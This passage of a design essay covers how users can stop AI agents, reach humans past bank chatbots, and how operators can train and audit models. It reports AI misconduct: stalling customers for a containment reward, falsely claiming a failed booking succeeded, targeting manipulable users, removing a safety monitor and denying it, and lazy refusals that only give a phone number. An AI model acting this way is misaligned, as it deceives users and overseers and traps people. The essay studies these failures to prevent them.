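> I've stopped and won't buy anything else. I booked a €240 flight to Lisbon for Friday 12 March, which you can cancel for a full refund until midnight. A €180 room is on hold until 6 p.m., and you pay nothing if the hold lapses. The airline and the hotel have your name and email address, and that can't be undone. Do you want me to carry on, cancel the flight, or leave the rest to you?

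Users can easily overlook the information an agent has given away. The airline can refund €240, but the agent can't take back a passport number it has given a company.

Sometimes an agent can't tell whether its last action went through. If it sent a hotel payment a second before the user told it to stop, and the hotel hasn't answered, the room may or may not be booked. The agent's report to the user should list that payment as unknown, and the agent should check with the hotel without trying to pay again. Listing the payment as "pending" could lead the user to book another room and pay for two.

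The report should also show the evidence for each item. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how 36 people oversaw AI agents, participants ran tests and inspected the results but often missed silent defects because they never produced the evidence that would have exposed them. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects on some tasks than on others. A user who takes over the Lisbon trip could make the same mistake. If the agent reports the flight as "done" but has booked the wrong Friday, she may carefully choose a hotel for the wrong weekend. The report should take the date, name and price from the airline's confirmation, not the model's own account, and put them next to what she asked for.

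Nadella wants every meaningful action by a model to leave "tamper-proof human readable evidence", and doesn't want any model to check its own work. Both rules would help here, because an agent's report on the state of a task is most useful when the agent has made a mistake.

### A record for whoever takes over

When an agent does part of a longer job, the person who takes over may not be the one who delegated the work. Whoever takes over needs to know who asked for what, what the agent did and who approved it. Shahid, Suttie and Black's *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI for recording this information.

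Under the protocol, people and agents share a workspace, and a program called the Coordinator checks each message against the workspace's rules. If it accepts the message, it changes the task's state and adds an entry to a log, and it must do both or neither. A task therefore can't pass from the agent to a person without a log entry. The log can also record what evidence the agent relied on and how a person changed its work.

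The protocol has commands for most of the five ways to take back a task:

- Pausing and stopping have the commands "pause" and "cancel".
- Undoing has "rollback", which adds a correction to the log and leaves the earlier entries in place. If the user cancelled her flight, the log would show both the booking and the cancellation. The airline would still have to send the refund.
- Taking over has a set of handoff commands, which transfer work that is already under way and can include a summary.
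- Withdrawing access is only partly covered. The workspace can remove an agent from its members, but the protocol doesn't secure outside tools or passwords, so somebody has to cancel the agent's access to a card separately.

The protocol largely lets its users decide what records contain. A company could follow every rule and still hand over a summary that reads "trip partly booked", so the protocol should also require the items in the state report.

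Shahid and colleagues treat all the control commands as privileged, which makes sense in an office where a stranger shouldn't be able to reverse a colleague's work. They suggest that a rollback might require an extra identity check. Pausing shouldn't require one, because a mistaken pause delays the user by only a few minutes, but if she has to find a code on her phone first, the agent may pay for the room in the meantime. It is safer to let everyone involved pause easily and to require checks only for resuming and undoing.

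The protocol is still a draft, which its designers consider ready for experiments and early pilots. Their two working versions show that the records can be kept consistently, but not that the records help people take over tasks more successfully.

### Making the agent ask before it continues

So far, the user has had to tell the agent to stop. She can't do that if she is asleep or doesn't know that anything has gone wrong. Under the opposite default, the agent stops when it reaches a limit and needs her approval to continue.

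She could give the agent a €500 budget and a 6 p.m. deadline, and require it to check in before paying for anything non-refundable. If she forgets about it, the most she can lose is €500, and the deadline keeps the agent from trying hotel after hotel all night. The task now ends if she does nothing, so she no longer bears the burden of starting the exit.

But work then stalls while she is away. Shahid and colleagues offer a partial solution they call a "whisper", which is a short question with fixed answers, a deadline and a default if nobody replies. The agent could ask at 4 p.m. whether she wants the room, and let the hold lapse if she hasn't answered by 6 p.m. The default should spend no money and commit her to nothing, unless she has agreed to something else.

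Checks are more useful during a task than at the end. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners give AI assistants permission, cites earlier research in which users preferred to confirm steps along the way, because one early mistake can spoil everything after it and force a restart. If an agent has the wrong date for a wedding, it will book the flight, room and taxi for the wrong day.

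Checking even earlier takes less effort. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers, besides reviewing an agent's work afterwards, configure it to avoid mistakes they expect and revise its plan with it before it starts. Someone booking a trip is less likely than a developer to foresee an agent's mistakes, but she can easily correct a date in a four-line plan.

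*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of check in Amazon's service for building agents. With "user confirmation", a person approves a proposed action. With "return of control", the person can change the details or add information before the action goes ahead, and so takes back a small part of the task. Return of control is better suited to booking a hotel, since the person may well want to accept the proposed hotel but change the stay to two nights.

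### Approval fatigue

The simplest way to build these checks is to have the agent ask about every action. Suppose the trip takes 40 actions and she spends 15 seconds on each request. The requests take only ten minutes in total, but they are spread over an afternoon and keep her from concentrating on anything else. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that following an agent too closely turned them from someone who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

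People who get too many approval requests stop reading them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls this "approval fatigue" and points out that the user has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 25.2% of survey respondents reported that their attention was limited or had declined over time. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. The participants work with software, so a traveller who understands the requests less well may not do any better.

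The experiment on permission rules suggests that approval requests can give little protection. The 34 participants who were asked to approve actions as they came up each got requests for seven actions that went beyond the task, and they approved 40% of these on average, or nearly three each. The experiment doesn't prove that fatigue was the cause, because some participants may have read the requests carefully and thought the actions were harmless. Participants may also have cared less than they would have if their own files or money had been at risk.

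Participants who had written their own rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them. This is much higher than the earlier figure, but the two percentages cover different mixes of actions, because these participants saw only the actions that their rules told the agent to ask about. So *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* doesn't conclude that writing rules made people more careless about later requests.

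Constant approval requests bring back much of the burden that the limits were meant to remove. They also give the operator an excuse, because it can answer any complaint by pointing out that the user clicked "approve". An operator that asks for approval 40 times shouldn't treat the 37th click as good evidence that the user accepted a charge.

It should ask only where her answer could prevent a real loss.

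| What the agent is about to do | Should it ask first? |
|---|---|
| Compare flights | No. This commits her to nothing. |
| Place a free hold on a room | No, but the hold belongs in the next report. |
| Pay for a refundable flight within the budget | No, if she has approved the plan. |
| Pay for a non-refundable room | Yes. |
| Give her passport number to a new company | Yes, because nobody can take it back. |
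| Go €20 over the budget | Yes, even though the sum is small. She set the limit. |

That might leave three or four requests. She could spend a minute on each and still save more than half of the ten minutes.

The stop button matters more when an agent asks for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* summarises data from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, on how people use its agents. Experienced users let the agent proceed without approval more often, but they also interrupted it more often. They seem to watch for trouble and step in instead of checking every action. They may also interrupt more because an agent that runs for longer without asking gives them more to interrupt. Either way, a product that only lets people intervene when the agent asks would suit its most experienced users badly. In the same data, agents checked in more often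 as tasks became more complex.

### Agents that face a company's chatbot

A user can also send an agent to deal with a company's chatbot for her. The bank's customer could tell her agent to get the $150 charge removed and leave it to repeat the transaction number or wait an hour for an employee. The fictional bank that transfers customers only after four requests would delay the agent by a few seconds.

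This removes most of the time it takes to get out. It also removes any sorting by need that resulted from the hassle, because a customer with a trivial question can now persist as long as one who can't pay her rent.

The effect on the bank's employees depends on when the agents ask for a human. In the earlier example, the bank has 1,000 customers, and its chatbot serves 100 of them badly. Suppose 400 customers, with the same mix of problems, start to use agents, and the other 600 behave as before.

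| | Requests for a human | Requests from badly served customers | Badly served customers who never ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses an agent | 150 | 60 | 40 |
| Agents always ask for a human | 490 | 76 | 24 |
| Agents ask only if the chatbot hasn't solved the problem | 130 | 76 | 24 |

Both kinds of agent help the same 16 people who would otherwise have given up. But the number of requests more than triples with agents that always ask, which adds about $2,000 to the bank's costs at $6 per request. The more selective agents reduce the number of requests slightly. These figures are invented, and a real agent will sometimes misjudge whether a problem is solved, but the people who build agents may be able to do as much to prevent a flood of requests as the bank can.

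If AI agents always ask for a human, their requests don't show which customers need one. Nine out of ten of these requests come from customers whom the chatbot has served well, the same proportion as among all customers. Having the chatbot try again won't help identify the customers who need a human, because these agents will repeat the request whatever it offers. The bank should have employees record whether each agent's request was necessary, as it does for a sample of requests from people. If an agent's requests are no more informative than chance, the bank can ask it to specify what remains unsolved before an employee looks at the case. The customer should still be able to get a human by asking personally.

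The bank will be tempted to add hassle that agents can't get through, such as a puzzle or a rule that customers must phone. That would put the work back on people, including those who never had an agent. It can protect the queue in less harmful ways:

1. Give each case one place in the queue, however many times the agent asks.
2. Use callbacks, so that agents don't occupy phone lines.
3. Apply the same rules about urgency to agents' cases as to people's.
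4. Check that the customer authorised the agent, and for what, before it sees her account or changes anything.

Two machines can also get stuck in a loop with each other. The bank's chatbot shows the transaction record, the customer's agent replies that the charge is wrong, and the exchange can repeat indefinitely. The customer is still in an automated loop, even though she is asleep. Her agent needs a limit, such as two exchanges without new information, after which it should ask for a human. If none is available, it should wake her in time to make the card payment due at midnight.

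She also needs to decide in advance what the agent may accept. The shop that sold faulty $60 headphones could offer a $15 voucher to close the claim, and an agent told to "sort it out" might take it. A settlement that gives up the rest of her money is hard to reverse, so the agent should ask her before accepting.

If she tells the agent to stop while it is talking to the bank, it should leave the chat and report anything it has agreed to. The bank shouldn't treat the agent's departure as the end of the dispute, because she has taken the task back and still wants her $150.

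## Training a model to let people go by default

Every design so far relies on a model that notices when someone wants to leave and responds appropriately. An operator can instruct the model to do this, but the instructions compete with whatever the model learned in training. If training rewarded the model for keeping people from leaving, it will tend to do that.

Most operators rent a model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so they start from that developer's rules. They can add their own rules through written instructions and fine-tuning, which means training the model further on their own examples. Training a model to let people go by default takes five steps: write the rule, remove any reward for keeping people from leaving, build examples, train the model to judge when it is likely to be wrong, and decide what to leave to ordinary software.

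### Write the rule

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which it published in January 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

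Both companies reject keeping people talking for its own sake. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". "Non-beneficial" is open to argument, since a companion app could claim its lonely users benefit from every extra minute. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to optimise for engagement or reliance at all. It wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a caring friend, because the friend does them good.

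They also take a similar view of what users want. The new Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that works only for "immediate approval" and against one that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model may mention something the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as her decision. A bank's chatbot could therefore tell a customer that it can open a dispute right now, but it shouldn't conclude that she would be happier with that than with the person she asked for.

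The companies differ more on what a model should tell users when a business has restricted it. Anthropic wants Claude to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere, and the business can't switch this off. In the previous year's version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) also told the model to be explicit when it can't fulfil an instruction. But in one of its examples, a user of a recipe app asks for sports news, and in the approved reply the assistant says that its expertise is recipes and offers cooking tips.

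That reply is harmless in a recipe app, but in a bank it is the kind that kept the customer with the $150 charge in the automated loop when she asked for a person. Anthropic's rule handles exits better, though a customer also needs to know who can help her.

Neither document settles whether the bank can delay transferring customers to a person. OpenAI prohibited the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or other model providers, which doesn't cover a bank that wants to save on staff. Instructions from a business also outrank those from its users, so "don't transfer anyone before the fourth request" would normally override "get me a person". OpenAI gives businesses this freedom because it trusts that those with overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market". That may be true of recipe apps, but benefits agencies don't compete for users.

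The operator therefore has to write its own rule. The bank's might read:

> When someone shows that they want to leave, let them. If they want to end the conversation or stop a task, stop first and ask any questions afterwards. If they want to talk to a person, start the handoff. You may first make one specific offer of help, but only for the types of case on the approved list. Keep someone longer only for a reason on the bank's list, and tell them the reason. If you can't do what they want, say so and tell them who can.

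The operator also has to decide who may change each part. OpenAI separates hard rules, which neither businesses nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. Letting people end a conversation should be a hard rule, because the operator loses almost nothing by it. The offer of help can be a default that each department may remove. A user can also change a default, as the student did when she asked her assistant not to let her stop before 1,000 words. OpenAI lets users override some defaults only by an explicit instruction, and the same should apply here. A model shouldn't take someone's long evenings in an app as a sign that she wants it to argue when she leaves.

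In 2025, OpenAI added two useful requirements for AI agents. Every delegated task must have a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user approves more work, and any other agents it brings in must obey a request to stop.

Writing a rule doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. It had explained in March that training can lag behind the rules, can accidentally teach the opposite, and can never cover every situation.

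### Remove the rewards for holding people

In reinforcement learning, a model generates different replies, a scoring system gives each a reward, and training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. The model will learn whatever behavior is rewarded, even if nobody intended it.

Suppose the chatbot can't help a customer, and she asks for a person. The chatbot can hand her over at once or first ask her for more details, up to three times. Each time it asks, she has a 30% chance of giving up. The chatbot earns one point if she leaves without reaching a person. The last column uses the earlier costs of $6 for a handoff and $40 for an unsolved problem.

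| Questions before the handoff | Chance she gives up | Average reward for containment | Average cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | $6.00 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.30 | $16.20 |
| 2 | 51% | 0.51 | $23.34 |
| 3 | 66% | 0.66 | $28.34 |

The chatbot's most damaging reply is the one that scores highest. It can learn to stall without any concept of stalling, from just a few thousand conversations in which "Could you tell me a little more?" happened to score better than "I'm connecting you now".

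The obvious fix is to use the last column as the reward, so that the chatbot loses 6 points for a handoff and 40 for an unsolved problem. Handing over immediately then scores best. But this works only if the bank knows that a customer who gave up still has her problem. If it records her silence as success, the chatbot avoids the 40-point penalty and loses an average of only 2.06 points by asking three questions, compared with 6 for an immediate handoff. It will therefore learn to stall again, even though the reward seems fair.

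The bank should therefore count silence after an exit request as a failure unless it has evidence that the problem was solved. It can get that evidence by calling a random sample of people who asked for a person and then went quiet. If half of them did get their answer, it can penalize the chatbot 20 points for each silence instead of 40.

Rewarding session length causes the same trouble in companion apps. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes how Chai Research, which makes one of the apps in the farewell audit, did this. The company trained a second model to predict which replies would keep a conversation going. The chatbot then wrote several candidate replies, and the system sent the one this model scored highest. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users came back. Some of those users probably enjoyed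 the better conversation. But a reply could score well either by telling a good story or by making it awkward to leave, so a system built this way will use both.

Immediate ratings come from the user herself, but they are less safe than they seem because she gives them before she knows how things turned out. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a booking assistant learned to tell users it had made their booking when the system had returned an error. When only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly.

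Those models are old and the users weren't real, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in products, but the incentive hasn't changed. If a chatbot tells the bank's customer "All sorted!" at 11.30 p.m., she will give it five stars, then find the $150 still on her statement a week later. Ratings can also be unfairly low, as the AI agent's probably were at Taobao.

An operator can still collect ratings, as long as it asks for them after the outcome is known and doesn't train on them alone. If a user has tried to end a conversation, the operator should leave everything after the goodbye out of the reward, so that the model isn't rewarded for getting her to stay.

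An operator that rents its model can't remove rewards the developer used earlier. It can only test for their effects and train against them with examples.

### Build examples in pairs

A model learns a boundary best from pairs of replies to the same message, one good and one bad. OpenAI uses such pairs in the Spec, often for hard requests near the line between acceptable and unacceptable. An operator needs many more pairs, which should cover requests in all the forms people use.

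| What the customer writes | Good reply | Bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Agent." | "I'm connecting you now. The wait is about four minutes." | "Happy to help! What is your question about?" |
| "I've told you this three times." | "I'm not getting this right. Would you like a person?" | The transaction record again |
| "GET ME A HUMAN, YOU USELESS THING" | The same reply as to "Agent." | "I can tell you're frustrated. Let's work through it together." |
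| "Sorry to be a nuisance, but could somebody possibly ring me at some point?" | "Of course. What time would suit you?" | "No trouble at all! Is there anything else?" |
| "Never mind." (The dispute isn't open.) | "I'll stop here. The charge is still on your account. Reply 'person' at any time and someone will call you." | "Great, glad I could help!" |
| "Put me through to someone about my account." (She hasn't passed the identity check.) | "I need to check who you are first, because the employee will see your account. It takes about a minute." | "For your security, please describe your issue in more detail." |
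| "Can I talk to someone about getting a new PIN?" (New PINs are on the approved list.) | "I can send you one now or connect you to a person. Which would you like?" | "I can send you one. What are the last four digits of your card?" |
| "Do I have to speak to a person to raise my card limit?" | "No, I can do that here. What limit would you like?" | "I'm connecting you to a person now." |

The last row isn't an exit request. Without rows like it, a model could score perfectly by starting a handoff whenever the word "person" appeared.

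The training data needs as many examples of polite requests for a human as angry ones. If an operator takes its examples from old transcripts in which employees stepped in mainly when customers began to shout, the model will learn to hand customers over mainly when they shout. That is a user-justifies design with anger as the justification, and it fails people who were brought up not to make a fuss. It also produces the late, bad-tempered handoffs that went worst at Taobao.

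Some pairs should run over several messages, because the right reply changes as the conversation goes on. "I can send you a new PIN now, or connect you to a person" is a good answer to a first request but a bad answer to a second. The training set should contain both cases, with everything else the same. The identity check is an acceptable reason to delay a customer who hasn't passed it, but a pretext if she passed it two minutes ago. Changing one fact at a time makes it harder for the model to learn a shortcut.

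Pairs of good and bad replies teach a model little when the better reply is obvious. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec because several considerations all point to the same answer, so neither a reader nor the model learns what to do when they conflict. A set of exit examples would have a similar flaw if every bad reply were rude as well as obstructive, because the model might learn to obstruct politely. The bad replies should be as warm and well written as the good ones.

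There is some evidence that a small number of preference pairs can help. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a customer service system at a financial trading platform that chooses between answering from a library of common questions, asking the customer to clarify, and handing over to a human. They trained the model that makes this choice on 117 pairs drawn from its past mistakes, using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely.

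| What the pairs taught | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Ask a question instead of giving a wrong answer | 53 |
| Give a better answer instead of a wrong one | 38 |
| Give an answer instead of asking a needless question | 26 |

The system then handled 181 of 200 test conversations correctly from start to finish, up from 173. Wu and colleagues don't claim that the difference is statistically significant, and the gain of eight conversations could be partly luck. In one corrected case, a customer wrote "Unfreeze my withdrawal". The old model asked a generic question, and the new one explained the restriction on the withdrawal. If the customer needed that explanation, the new model saved them one round of the loop.

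None of the 117 pairs concerned handoffs, so the result doesn't show that the same method would teach a model to let people go. It does support mixing pairs that reward opposite behaviors. If all 117 had rewarded asking instead of answering, the model might have started asking everybody questions.

Each handoff to an employee also provides training data. The screen shows what the customer wrote, what the chatbot tried and which answers it considered, and the employee marks what the chatbot should have done. But this misses the people who gave up before they reached anyone, whose conversations contain the clearest examples of wrongful holds. To find those, an operator has to have employees read a sample of conversations that ended just after a customer showed that she wanted to leave.

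### Train the model to judge when it may be wrong

Even when a model grants every exit request, the customer still has to ask. To spare her some of that work, the model has to detect when it is probably wrong and offer to transfer her to a person before she asks. In April 2026, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well language models do this, in the same paper that supplied the threshold for handing a customer over.

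Eight models made yes-or-no predictions based on records of real human decisions. They predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films someone would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a human.

The researchers wanted to separate a model's caution from its opinion of its own ability, so they added a clue with a known accuracy. For instance, they might tell a model that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. By varying the clue, they could find the accuracy at which each model passed on half of its decisions.

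| Model | Accuracy at which it passes on half its decisions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A figure over 100% means that, on the fitted trend, the model would hand off more than half of its decisions even if it were always right. Nobody told the models what an error or a handoff would cost, so none of these figures is wrong in itself. But they show how much an operator leaves to chance if it simply installs a model. Given the bank's costs, the threshold should be 85%. Mistral Small would match that by luck, while GPT-5-mini would keep many customers it should release.

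Neither size nor maker predicts the result. The two GPT-5 models are 38 points apart, and the two Qwen models are 25 apart. All of them are small or old by the standards of December 2026, so the figures are of little use for choosing a model now. An operator has to measure its own model, and measure again whenever the developer replaces it.

The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the clue, they could infer each model's estimate from its behaviour. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80% against a true accuracy of 78%. But its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loan decisions and as much as 27 points too high on some toxic comments. A bank that checked only the average would miss both errors, and would send away customers with easy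 questions while keeping those with hard ones.

#### Prompting with costs and reasoning

The easiest remedy is to tell the model how bad mistakes are. The researchers told two models that a wrong action is four times as bad as passing the decision on, so a model should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. They also let the models reason longer before answering. The table shows how often each model made the better choice by this measure.

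| Help given | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither reasoning nor being given the costs helped Qwen much alone. Reasoning improved its predictions but also made it pass on fewer of them, so it acted too often. It had to reason about the costs to improve much. Even with both kinds of help, Qwen made the wrong choice about one time in five, and GPT-5-mini about one time in eight.

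#### Fine-tuning

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen on worked examples. In each, the model read the accuracy from the clue, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio, and passed the decision to a human if the result was above 1. For example, if the clue is right 70% of the time and errors cost four times as much as a handoff, the result is 4 × 0.30 = 1.2, so a human should decide.

After this training, Qwen chose the lower-cost option in 98% to 100% of cases, however the researchers worded the costs. It was also right every time on the film ratings, which they had kept out of its training, so it had learned a procedure and not just a set of answers.

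But the model could carry out the procedure only when somebody supplied the accuracy. Without that figure, its score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even 84% overstates how well the model chooses when to hand off a decision. If an error is 50 times as bad as a handoff, the threshold is 98%, so a model that estimates an 80% chance of being correct will hand off, which is nearly always the right choice. The exact estimate matters only when it is close to the threshold. When an error was four times as bad as a handoff, which puts the threshold at 75%, the model made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time.

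This matters for a working chatbot because it has to estimate its own accuracy on each customer's message. Suppose the bank's chatbot guesses 80% for every case. Its reasoning would look careful in the log, but it would treat every customer the same way. With the bank's threshold of 85%, it would send everyone to an employee, including the man who wants the opening hours. If an error cost $20 instead of $40, the threshold would be 70%, and it would keep everyone, including the woman with the $150 charge.

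The bank therefore has to tell the chatbot how often its answers are right. Employees can check a sample of answers for each type of case to get a figure, such as 99% for opening hours and 55% for disputed charges. Where the bank has no figure, it should tell the chatbot so and have it offer to connect the customer with a person. The bank should also keep separate figures for customers who have asked for a human, since the chatbot's answers to them are right less often.

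The experiment has a more basic limit as evidence about exits, which is that it tests the model's uncertainty and nobody in it asks to leave. A model trained only this way might receive a customer's request for a person, correctly estimate that it is right in 92% of cases like hers, and keep her even though she asked to leave. The operator should therefore use the model's estimate only to decide when to offer a handoff that nobody has requested, and whether to make the single offer of help after a first request.

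### When the model sends everyone away

Training against wrongful holds can go too far. With 1,000 customers, 100 of them badly served, the earlier costs give these totals:

| Rule | Handoffs | Badly served customers who don't reach a human | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 0 | 100 | $4,000 |
| Hand over everyone who asks | 150 | 40 | $2,500 |
| Hand over everyone | 1,000 | 0 | $6,000 |

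Handing over everyone costs more than handing over nobody, and that is before counting the longer queue for people with urgent problems.

A model can learn this behaviour from a reward that seems cautious. Suppose it gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 9 for a wrong one and gets 0 for a handoff. It will do best by handing over every case where it is less than 90% sure. If it is also a little underconfident, it will hand over most cases that take any effort, such as a dispute with three transactions and a refund in another currency. These are often the cases where a capable model could save the customer the most time.

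The easiest way for a model to avoid work is to tell the customer that it can't help and give her a phone number, which is worse still. This isn't a handoff by the standard Mazza and Levi use. If the scoring system counts it as one, the model gets credit for releasing her even though she is no closer to a person who can remove the charge.

The operator can correct for this in three ways. The reward should subtract the real cost of each handoff and give no credit for providing a phone number. Employees should mark the handed-off cases that the chatbot could have solved, so that someone notices if they increase after an update. Some training pairs should use a needless handoff as the bad reply, but only when the customer hasn't asked for a person. Penalizing handoffs that customers requested would teach the model to argue with them.

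### Leave the limits to fixed code

A model will sometimes get an exit wrong, however well it is trained. Some parts of an exit are too important to risk that error, and others are so simple that a model adds nothing. OpenAI notes that the Spec covers only the model, while the whole product also includes monitoring and other layers of protection.

Dividing the work between a language model and ordinary code, as the trading platform's system does, is a good way to limit clarifying questions. The model reads each message and may signal that the customer seems to need a human. The code then decides whether to hand over, using fixed rules and counts of the requests for a human and the clarifying questions so far. As Wu and colleagues put it, the model can ask, "while workflow state decides when asking stops".

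Code is also easier to check than trained behavior. An auditor can read a rule that allows two questions, and a model update won't change that rule. Neither a customer nor a thief can get an exception by arguing.

But fixed code can enforce a user-justifies design as strictly as a system-justifies one. The fictional bank's rule of four requests would be simple to program. Wu and colleagues don't publish their limits, so an outsider can't tell how many times a customer has to ask. They also reset the system's memory of the case when the customer changes the subject, so that details of one problem don't get mixed into the next. If a customer asks to speak to a person about a charge and then mentions that her card is missing, her first request may no longer count. The system should keep counting it, because she may have changed the subject in the hope of reaching a person.

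Their results don't settle whether the division works for handoffs. After the launch, reviewers judged that the new system had handled 89.5% of 1,508 conversations correctly, and the older one 79.0% of another 1,508. The two systems served customers who came in by different routes, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. Wu and colleagues don't report separately how often the system handed over the right people.

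A sensible division gives language to the model and limits to the code.

| Task | Who should do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise that "this is useless" is an exit request | Model | No list of keywords covers everything people write |
| Act on the "end chat", "person" and "stop" buttons | Code | The meaning is certain |
| Write the offer of help and the summary for the employee | Model | Both depend on the details of the case |
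| Count offers and questions across the whole case | Code | A model can lose count in a long conversation |
| Supply the accuracy for each type of case | Code, from checked samples | A model may invent it |
| Block payments after "stop" | Code | The model may misread the message or carry on |
| Accept a reason for keeping someone | Code, from the operator's list | The model shouldn't be able to add to it |
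| End a hold when its time runs out | Code | It has to work even if the model fails |

When the model and the code disagree, the system should normally release the customer. If the model detects an exit request, the code should be able to delay the handoff only for a reason on the list. If the model misses the request but the customer has pressed the button, the code should release them anyway. If the model crashes or returns something the software can't read, the customer should get a person or a callback rather than an error message. This will produce some needless releases, which the operator can count and reduce. Letting either side veto an exit would produce wrongful holds, which are much harder to count because the people affected tend to drop out of contact.

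For AI agents, the code that stops the agent also has to be out of the model's reach, because a stop button that the agent can edit gives the user little protection. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

Dividing the work also makes mistakes easier to fix, provided the system logs what each part did. Suppose a customer had to ask for a person three times. If the model failed to recognise "can somebody ring me?" as a request for a person, it needs more training examples of polite requests. If it recognised each request but the code was set to wait for the third, more training won't help, and somebody at the bank has to change that setting.

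## Auditing whether people can get out

A bank that corrects a setting like that still has to check whether its customers now get out of the loop. Regulators, journalists and consumer groups may want to check too, but they usually can't see the bank's code or logs. The audit below starts with tests an outsider can run from an ordinary customer's account, then adds checks that use the bank's records.

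The auditor should pick one exit and set a limit before testing anything. For the bank, the limit might be that at most 5% of first requests for a person are refused without explanation. An auditor who sets the limit after testing can choose one that makes the bank pass or fail.

### What to measure

| Measure | What the auditor counts | Can an outsider measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Requests recognised | Share of exit requests that the system treats as requests to leave | Yes |
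| Turns to exit | Messages a person sends from the first request until they get out | Yes |
| Minutes to exit | Time from the first request until they get out | Yes |
| Explained holds | Requests after which the system keeps the person and states an accepted reason | Yes |
| Unexplained holds | Requests after which it keeps the person without an accepted reason | Yes |
| Wrongful holds | People kept in the loop who should have got out, whatever reason they heard | In part, because some reasons depend on private records |
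| Needless releases | People sent to a human whom the system would have served well | No, because employees have to judge the cases |
| Abandonment | People who ask to leave, don't get out and go silent | No, because it takes logs and follow-up calls |

An explained hold can still be wrongful, for example if the chatbot asks for an identity check that the customer has already passed.

The auditor also has to decide when to stop timing an exit. If she is trying to end a conversation, the exit is complete when the system has sent its last message. If she wants to reach a person, it is complete when someone who can act on her case replies, not when the chatbot writes "I'm connecting you now". If she asks for a review, it is complete when someone who could have changed the original decision has ruled on it. If she is stopping a delegated task, it is complete after the agent's last action. If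 that action is a hotel payment two minutes after she says "stop", the exit took two minutes.

Averages hide the people who have the most trouble getting out. If nine customers get out in two minutes and the tenth takes an hour, the average is nearly eight minutes, which is not close to any customer's actual time. Reporting the median and the time for the slowest tenth is better. People who never got out have no exit time, so the auditor should report them separately. Otherwise the bank's figures improve whenever its slowest customers give up.

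### Sending in test callers

The simplest way to test an exit is to try to use it. Test callers follow a script so that they all try equally hard. Without a script, a stubborn caller would get out of a system in which a timid caller would get stuck.

A script for the bank might read:

> You want to know how to dispute a card payment. Ask for a person in your first message. If the chatbot asks you a question, answer it once, then ask for a person again. Stop when you reach someone who can open a dispute, after five requests, or after an hour.

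The requests should use real customers' wording, which an outsider can find in published complaints and online forums. The scripts need the same variety as the training examples, including messages that mention a person without asking for one, plus some misspellings. Testers should also run the tests late at night and at busy times.

Testers shouldn't report a fraud that didn't happen, because the bank would have to investigate it. A regulator can ask the bank for test accounts with invented transactions. Other outsiders can use their own accounts and ask genuine questions, as in the script above. Both kinds of test take up employees' time, but 200 conversations of two minutes each add up to less than seven hours.

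### Deciding whether the bank has failed

Suppose the testers make 200 first requests for a person and meet 18 unexplained refusals. That is 9%, which is above the 5% limit, but the testers might have been unlucky. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. With *p* as the measured rate, *n* as the number of tests and *z* = 1.96, one standard formula (the Wilson interval) is

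(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

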